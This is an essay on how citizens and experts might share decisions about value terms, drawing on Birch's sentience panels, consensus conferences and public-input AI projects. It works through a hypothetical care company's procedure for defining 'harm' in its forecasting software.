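The organisers of the Citizens' Summit asked participants about their values and left the policy options to a working group of experts. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who defends democracy because it gives people an equal say, has argued for a similar division of labour, in which citizens choose the aims of their society and politicians, officials and experts work out the means. A voter who cannot design a sewage works can still judge whether cleaner rivers are worth higher water bills. The engineers must then pursue the aim the voters chose, even if they would prefer another.

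The principle works best when everyone can tell whether the means achieve the aim, and people often can't tell when the aim contains a value term. Suppose residents and families tell the care company to avoid harm and leave the means to its engineers. The engineers then have to define "harm" for the software. The broad reading flags almost four times as many forecasts as the narrow one, so engineers who choose between them are deciding what the residents' aim was, even though writing the definition looks like a technical job.

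On Christiano's principle, the translation question should go mostly to experts and the weight question to citizens. The meaning and revision questions don't clearly belong to either group, and the designs proposed or tried differ a good deal in who ends up answering them.

### Birch's panels on sentience

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) works out such a division in detail for beings that might be sentient, that is, able to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Scientists disagree about whether crabs, insects and some patients with brain injuries are sentient. Birch does not want to wait until they agree, or to have a lay panel choose between their theories.

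Birch (2025) therefore says in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* that decision-makers should ask whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. For a system to be a sentience candidate, the evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and must be rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of this, but further research might change its status. Birch counts crabs, octopuses and adult insects as candidates, and spiders and insect larvae as investigation priorities.

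Birch proposes that experts decide which beings are sentience candidates. That decision commits people to considering what precautions would be proportionate, but not to any particular protection. Citizens then decide which precautions are proportionate.

His main reason is what he calls the tyranny of expert values. In March 2020, epidemiologists advised the British government to close schools as soon as practicable. They were experts on how the virus would spread, but their advice also depended on the judgement that protecting intensive care beds mattered more than the harm to children. Birch objects that a small group made this trade-off for everyone, using its own values, without any democratic process to examine it. He does not say that the epidemiologists were wrong. He thinks adding ethicists would not have helped, because they can explain a conflict of values but have no special knowledge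 of how much each value should count.

A formula would not avoid the problem either. Some economists would judge policies by a common unit, the well-being-adjusted life-year, and leave the calculation to experts. Birch replies that whoever constructs the unit has already decided what well-being is. The care company would have the same problem if it scored plans by how satisfied residents will be. The man who came to like being around other people is glad of the change, so his plan would score well, and by choosing that measure the company would have settled his case before any panel met.

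### The four tests

Birch's panel has about 150 members, chosen by lot to resemble the population, and meets for six days. Members talk in groups of 10 to 25 and vote together. They can first invite others to join them, such as relatives of patients who can't speak for themselves. They then apply four tests to each proposed measure.

| Test | What experts report | What citizens decide |
|---|---|---|
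| Permissibility in principle | Which rights the measure would restrict | Whether it departs too far from shared values |
| Adequacy | How much each measure would reduce the risk | How much risk is acceptable |
| Reasonable necessity | The harms and costs of each measure that does enough | Whether the costs can be justified to the people who bear them |
| Consistency | How people have handled similar risks, and what new risks the measure creates | Whether to change the measure or break with past practice |

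Suppose the care company's panel considers a weekly cooking session for the woman whose meals arrive ready-made. Forcing her to attend would probably fail the first test, but inviting her would pass. A therapist could estimate how likely she is to keep the skill if she cooks once a week, and the panel would decide whether that is likely enough. The panel would then ask whether a monthly session would be enough. When it considers consistency, somebody might point out that the company does nothing for residents who are losing the ability to drive.

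Birch wants experts to state their uncertainty in standard phrases, so that "unlikely" means the same range of probabilities whoever says it. He also wants them to keep their opinions on the citizens' questions to themselves.

Birch's confidence in panels comes partly from experience. In 2021 and 2022 he answered questions at public dialogues on genome editing for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. He had worried about "expertise laundering", in which experts present their opinions to a panel and get them back as the will of the people, but he found that panel members deferred to the experts on science and disagreed with them on many questions of value. An expert report the Council published soon afterwards described intensive farming as "entrenched", and gave this as a reason to consider editing animals to suit their conditions. Birch thinks the public can judge better than experts what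 is truly entrenched.

This is one participant's impression, and it seems to conflict with Braisby and Hanlon's finding that people defer to biologists. But people may well defer to experts about what a salmon is and not about how to farm one. If so, the way the care company presents its question will matter a lot. Members who would argue with an engineer about what the system should avoid might accept the engineer's word if the same choice were presented as a question of classification.

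### Who decides what "sentient" means

In Birch's proposal, Birch himself defines "sentient", scientists judge which beings might fit the definition, and a panel of citizens decides how much people should do to protect a being that might suffer. The panel never votes on what "sentient" means or whether a crab is sentient. As a model for deciding what "harm" covers, the proposal therefore lacks the most important part, which is a way for citizens to decide what the word means and which cases it applies to.

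The company could try to borrow Birch's solution. Experts would list "harm candidates" (changes with a realistic chance of being harms), and citizens would choose precautions for each. The woman's loss of cooking skills would surely be on the list. The panel could then offer her cooking sessions without agreeing on whether the loss is a harm, much as Warnock's committee limited embryo research without agreeing on when life begins.

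This would be useful, but the comparison has a weakness. Whether a crab feels pain is plausibly a matter of fact, and biologists have evidence about it even though they disagree. In the woman's case, everyone may already know what will happen to her, and the doubt is about whether to call it harm. More evidence about her wouldn't make what happens to her a stronger or weaker candidate, so experts would have to compile the list from their own sense of what might be bad for people. Citizens could probably do that just as well, with experts adding changes that others would miss.

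### The critics of Birch's panels

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, doubt that the panels could work as Birch describes. They ask how each of 150 or more people could have a chance to speak, who would choose the policies on the agenda, and how members could learn enough about such technical disputes. They add that every proposal and every kind of being might need its own panel, which would have to meet again whenever important evidence appeared.

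The small groups deal with the first complaint, but if 150 members split into ten groups, a view that only two members hold will be missing from at least eight groups. Birch's power to invite extra members is meant to help with this.

Birch also has a partial answer to the problem of experts setting the agenda. He noticed that at Climate Assembly UK, a national panel on climate policy, experts had drawn up a short list of mostly moderate options. He proposes publishing such a list well before a panel meets and letting outside groups force the organisers to add feasible options. But someone has to judge what is feasible, and an official who dislikes an option can usually find a reason to rule it out.

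He also warns against making the options too general. At the Climate Assembly, 99% of members supported forests and better forest management. That verdict was consistent with both the Conservatives' 2019 general election promise to plant 30 million trees a year and Labour's promise to plant 100 million. Similarly, a panel's 99% vote against "harm" would not help the care company decide how to apply the word.

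Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's other complaint is that panels of humans will favour humans. Partly to provoke, they suggest that each species might have seats in proportion to its numbers, its chance of being sentient and how sentient it would be. If insects have a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience, their representatives would outnumber humans' by about a hundred to one. No real panel would agree to that, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask what justifies the difference. The care company has a milder version of this problem. Most people on a panel chosen by lot will be younger and healthier than the residents, and may not think much about what depending on a care plan is like.

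They accept that the obvious alternatives, such as leaving everything to politicians or scientists, are also unappealing. Their objection about workload seems the hardest to meet for a company that replaces its model every few months.

### Values in the experts' half

A deeper objection is that experts can't frame the question without using values. Wandrey and Halina argue in *Sentience and society* that Birch's framework doesn't sufficiently account for the non-epistemic values in science, which are values other than scientific ones such as accuracy. If they are right, the tyranny of expert values could persist through the briefing that experts give citizens.

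Birch's definition of a sentience candidate requires experts to judge which possibilities it would be irresponsible to ignore, and experiments can't measure irresponsibility. Birch admits that the line between adult insects and larvae is a judgement call on which expert panels could differ.

The choice of evidence matters too. British law lets ministers extend animal welfare protection to new kinds of animal only if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can suffer. According to *Ascribing Sentience*, the decision to rely on scientific evidence is not ethically neutral. Lakhany (2026), in *Walking the Tightrope*, makes a similar argument against Birch's framework. If all views about consciousness count, every living thing becomes a candidate and the framework gives no guidance. Counting only scientific evidence would mean taking a side in the dispute the framework was supposed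 to avoid. According to Lakhany, Birch treats the view that all life is conscious as reasonable, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read him as ruling it out, so it is at least unclear where he draws the boundary.

The care company's engineers would have to make such a choice as soon as they wrote their first description. Suppose the model gives a resident a 30% chance of losing the ability to cook. Should the briefing list this as a predicted loss? If p is the probability of the loss, it makes sense to list it when

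p × (cost of missing a real loss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a missed loss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the engineers should list every case with a probability above 20%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, they should list only those above 50%. Suppose the lower threshold gives 50 cases of unnoticed loss and the higher one gives 31. An engineer who uses the higher threshold out of habit leaves 19 residents off the list the panel sees, and may not think of this as a value judgement.

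Telling the engineers to be cautious doesn't solve the problem either. Żuradzki (2026), in *The varieties of precaution*, asks Birch to distinguish more clearly between forms of risk aversion that lead to different policies. Someone cautious about lost skills will want to intervene early, while someone cautious about interfering in people's lives will leave the woman and her ready-made meals alone until the evidence is stronger.

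One reply to the objection is to have experts state social goals as separate premises, as *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* recommends. The engineers would tell the panel that there are 50 cases if a missed loss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 31 if the two are equally bad. Members could then decide how bad a missed loss is compared with a false alarm, which is a question they can answer. This looks like the best reply wherever the engineers know they have made a choice.

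In *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries*, Badano argues that scientific advisers have a duty to follow public reason, roughly the idea that people should justify political decisions by reasons that others could accept. This duty would stop an engineer from favouring a reading because of a private conviction that old people ought to socialise. But respectable public reasons support all three readings of "harm", so the duty wouldn't settle which one the engineer should use.

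Others want the public's values to settle the choices that scientists have to make. Cairns observes in *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem* that such proposals are increasingly common, and that most work on them concerns how to find out what those values are. The company could hold a short session before the engineers start work to ask residents which mistakes they most want to avoid. But the engineers make hundreds of small decisions, and residents could consider only the few that somebody thought to mention.

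Asking experts to state their premises has a limit, because they can't state one they haven't noticed. *On elephants and octopuses* discusses the philosopher John's idea of "as-if" value judgements, which are so built into scientific methods that scientists don't notice making them. John therefore proposes several groups of experts, each giving its own partial view, like the blind men who each touch a different part of the elephant. If two teams with different habits describe the same forecasts, a hidden assumption may show up as a disagreement, but not if both teams share it. For example, two teams that learned their trade from incident reports might both leave out losses that nobody complained about.

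Birch's own procedure also gives citizens some protection, because the experts stay available while the groups deliberate and a member can ask why they called an outcome highly likely. His division of labour requires only that others can find and challenge the experts' values before the vote. This is easier to defend than the stronger claim that facts and values can be cleanly separated.

### Science courts and consensus conferences

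Other designs let people challenge the experts in different ways. In 1967 the American engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what came to be called a science court. Scientists on opposite sides of a dispute, such as whether a technology is safe, would present evidence and cross-examine each other, and a panel of judges would publish its findings of fact. Politicians would then decide what to do. In 1976 an American government task force recommended testing the idea, but the court never became an established institution.

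Kantrowitz wanted the judges to be scientists from other fields, so his plan gave lay people no part. It also relied on the separation of facts and values that critics now question. More recently, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has proposed a science court in which a jury of citizens would judge the experts' arguments.

Cross-examination would suit the care company's new variables. If the engineers describe a variable as "contentment", a rival team would have good reason to ask what medication the residents with high scores are taking. The rival team needs its own access to the model and to the residents, because otherwise it can only question the engineers' evidence. Members may also reward whichever side argues better, and a two-sided format can make a weak description look as credible as a well-supported one.

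In Danish consensus conferences, citizens framed the questions. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised the country's parliament, began holding them in 1987. Typically, about 15 lay people spent two weekends learning about a subject, then wrote the questions they wanted answered and helped choose the experts. At a public conference lasting several days, the experts answered the questions and the panel wrote a report. Experts could correct factual errors in the report but couldn't change its conclusions.

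This answers the complaint about agendas better than Birch's consultation does, because the people who decide also set the questions. A lay panel on the care system might ask why incident reports were ever the standard for harm, or what happens to residents who have no family to notice a change. An engineer might not think to raise either point. But members can't ask about a variable they have never heard of, so the experts still have to describe the system first, and those descriptions are limited in what they can convey.

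Fifteen people are also too few to represent a population. Even if the organisers chose members purely at random, a view held by 5% of the public would be missing from 46% of panels of 15 (0.95¹⁵). It would be missing from fewer than one in a thousand panels of 150. A company could combine the two designs by letting a small group write the questions and a much larger group vote.

### Public input to AI models

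AI developers have tried related arrangements. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a language model. On Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

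The participants voted without a briefing, expert witnesses or face-to-face discussion, so the experiment is better evidence about collecting opinions than about deliberation. The participants supplied the aims, the researchers edited the wording, and the training process determined what the words meant in any particular conversation. Two people could both vote for a statement against causing harm without learning that they disagreed about the woman who stopped cooking.

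*Chain of Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Andrew Konya and colleagues, divided the work almost exactly as Christiano recommends. Members of the public set objectives for how a language model should respond to messages about mental health. Mental health experts then wrote more specific rules to achieve those objectives, and a program used the rules to score the model's answers. The researchers estimated that at least 96% of the American public supported the objectives, give or take two points. The program's scores correlated strongly with experts' own ratings (0.84).

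The 96% resembles the Climate Assembly's vote for forests. An objective that nearly everyone accepts probably leaves the disputed cases open, and the experts then settle those cases when they write the rules. Suppose the public's objective is that people in distress should get support that doesn't harm them. The rule determines whether a comforting answer counts as harming someone by making them rely on the software, and the public didn't vote on the rule. The high correlation shows that the program applied the rules much as experts would, but not that the public would have written the same ones.

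Later projects dealt more with particular cases. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to contested requests, compared the results with its written rules for how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules. Stanford's 2025 forums on AI agents added briefings and discussion. In 2026 Anthis and colleagues experimented with AI agents that represent members of the public.

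None of these projects asked people to reinterpret a value term after a system's categories had changed. OpenAI's rankings came closest, because the way people rank answers reveals something about what they count as harmful. But the people ranking them judged answers written in ordinary language and never had to learn a new distinction first. The table compares the designs by who answers each part of the reinterpretation question.

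| Design | Who sets the question | Translation | Meaning and revision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's panels | Officials and experts, with additions from outside groups | Experts | Experts | Citizens |
| Kantrowitz's science court | The parties to the dispute and officials | Scientists as judges | Nobody in particular | Politicians |
| Consensus conference | Citizens | Experts, in answer to citizens | Citizens, if they raise it | Citizens, as advice |
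| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers and participants | Training process | Training process | Participants |
| *Chain of Alignment* | Researchers | Experts | Experts, when they write the rules | Participants |

Lay people have a say in how much weight values get in every design except Kantrowitz's. Only the consensus conference lets them discuss what a value word should cover, but they have to raise that question themselves.

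### A procedure for "harm"

The care company could combine these designs and put the missing question on the ballot. It would first appoint two teams of engineers and care specialists, with equal access to the model and residents' records. Each team would independently describe the 110 disputed forecasts in ordinary language and state any threshold it used. The teams would also include some forecasts on which all three readings agree, in case the readings share a mistake. The company would publish both teams' descriptions and the three readings, and let families and care workers propose a fourth reading.

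It would then choose 120 people by lot and divide them at random into two panels of 60. This is fewer than Birch recommends, but having two panels makes it possible to compare their answers. Panel A hears from one team and panel B from the other. Each panel splits into five groups of 12, which discuss the cases and question the experts separately. Before they see the final ballot, the groups write down any further questions they want answered.

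Next, members take an application test in which they sort 20 matched pairs of new forecasts according to the middle reading. Someone who guesses has only about one chance in 1,000 of getting at least 12 pairs right, so the company could set the pass mark at 12. It should explain the distinction again to people who fail and let them retake the test with new pairs, rather than send them home, since they may differ from the rest in age or education, and some may have more in common with the residents. If many people in one panel still fail, the problem is probably that team's briefing.

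Before voting, members also write down what they expect to happen to the residents in a dozen of the cases. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 12 | 38 | 10 | 60 |
| Panel B | 29 | 23 | 8 | 60 |

The middle reading gets 63% of the votes in panel A and 38% in panel B, a gap of 25 points. If the briefings made no difference and all 120 people voted independently, chance would typically produce a gap of about 9 points (the standard error). The observed gap is about 2.7 times as large, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time.

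But members of a group influence one another, so 12 votes from one group carry less information than 12 votes from strangers. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the size of the group, and ρ measures how much more alike votes are within groups than between them, from 0 if they are no more alike to 1 if votes within each group are identical. With groups of 12 and a ρ of only 0.1, the variance is 2.1 times as large, and the standard error rises from about 9 points to about 13. The gap is then 1.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

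The company can learn more from each group's votes. Here are two ways the same totals for the middle reading could have arisen.

| | Panel A's five groups | Panel B's five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Steady groups | 10, 8, 8, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 |
| Divided groups | 12, 12, 11, 2, 1 | 10, 9, 2, 1, 1 |

With the steady groups, every group in panel A gave the middle reading more votes than any group in panel B. If the briefings had no effect and the company had assigned the groups to them at random, the five highest groups would all have ended up in the same panel in only 2 of the 252 possible assignments, so the briefings almost certainly made a difference. With the divided groups, the gap between the panels is less than one standard error when each group counts as a single observation. Members' votes then seem to have depended mostly on which group they were in, and the company has learned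 very little about the briefings.

The groups should stay apart until the first vote. If all 60 members of a panel debated together, the company would have only one independent result for each briefing, and no statistical method could separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of one persuasive speaker.

### What to do about the gap

Even if the groups were steady, adding the panels together would show only what happens when half the members hear one briefing and half hear the other. A majority of members, 61 of 120, chose the middle reading, but a different pair of teams could easily have turned 61 into 55.

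The company should look first at the ballot, where each reading includes everything in the narrower one. Anyone who voted for the broad reading therefore also wants to count losses that nobody notices. In panel A, 48 members want to count them (38 + 10). In panel B, 31 of 60 do (23 + 8), even though the narrow reading got the most votes there. Both panels would therefore count the woman's loss of cooking skills as harm, though panel B only by a slim majority. Neither would count the case of the man who came to like company, since only 10 members of panel A and 8 of panel B want to count cases like his. The briefings mostly affected how many members wanted to count unnoticed losses.

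The next step is to compare members' written expectations. If most people in panel A expected the woman to lose the ability to cook within a year, and most people in panel B expected her to pick it up again easily, the panels disagreed about a fact. At least one briefing was wrong or unclear. The two teams have to resolve this before anyone votes again, with new evidence if necessary, because another vote wouldn't show which team was right.

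The members of both panels may instead have expected the same things and still voted differently. The cause is then more likely to be the wording, the choice of examples or the order of the cases. One team may have written that the woman "no longer has to cook" and the other that she "can no longer cook". The company could show both descriptions to new people, changing one phrase at a time, to find out which difference matters.

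The teams should then exchange places. Each panel would read the other briefing and watch the teams question each other, as in a science court, and its members would vote again in private. If support for the middle reading settles at similar levels, say 33 in one panel and 35 in the other, the first gap came from what each panel hadn't heard, and the company can defend the result. Some of that agreement may come from fatigue or a wish to finish, so a third panel that gets both briefings from the start would be a useful check.

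If the split remains, the company should publish it rather than look for a way of counting votes that hides it. The company could still act on whatever both panels accept. For example, the panels may agree that a care worker should visit whenever either briefing predicts that a resident will lose a skill, even if they disagree about whether the system must avoid the plan. The committee that residents and families elect would then have to choose a reading and be accountable for it.

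Two panels can't meet every few months, but they could say in advance when a new panel should be convened. Engineers might be free to connect the agreed rule to a new model after testing it on the 110 forecasts the panels have already considered and on 100 new ones that the two teams describe independently. If the new model changed the answer in more than five of these cases, the company would have to show them to a panel before installing the model. The threshold of five is arbitrary, but residents can check whether it has been exceeded.
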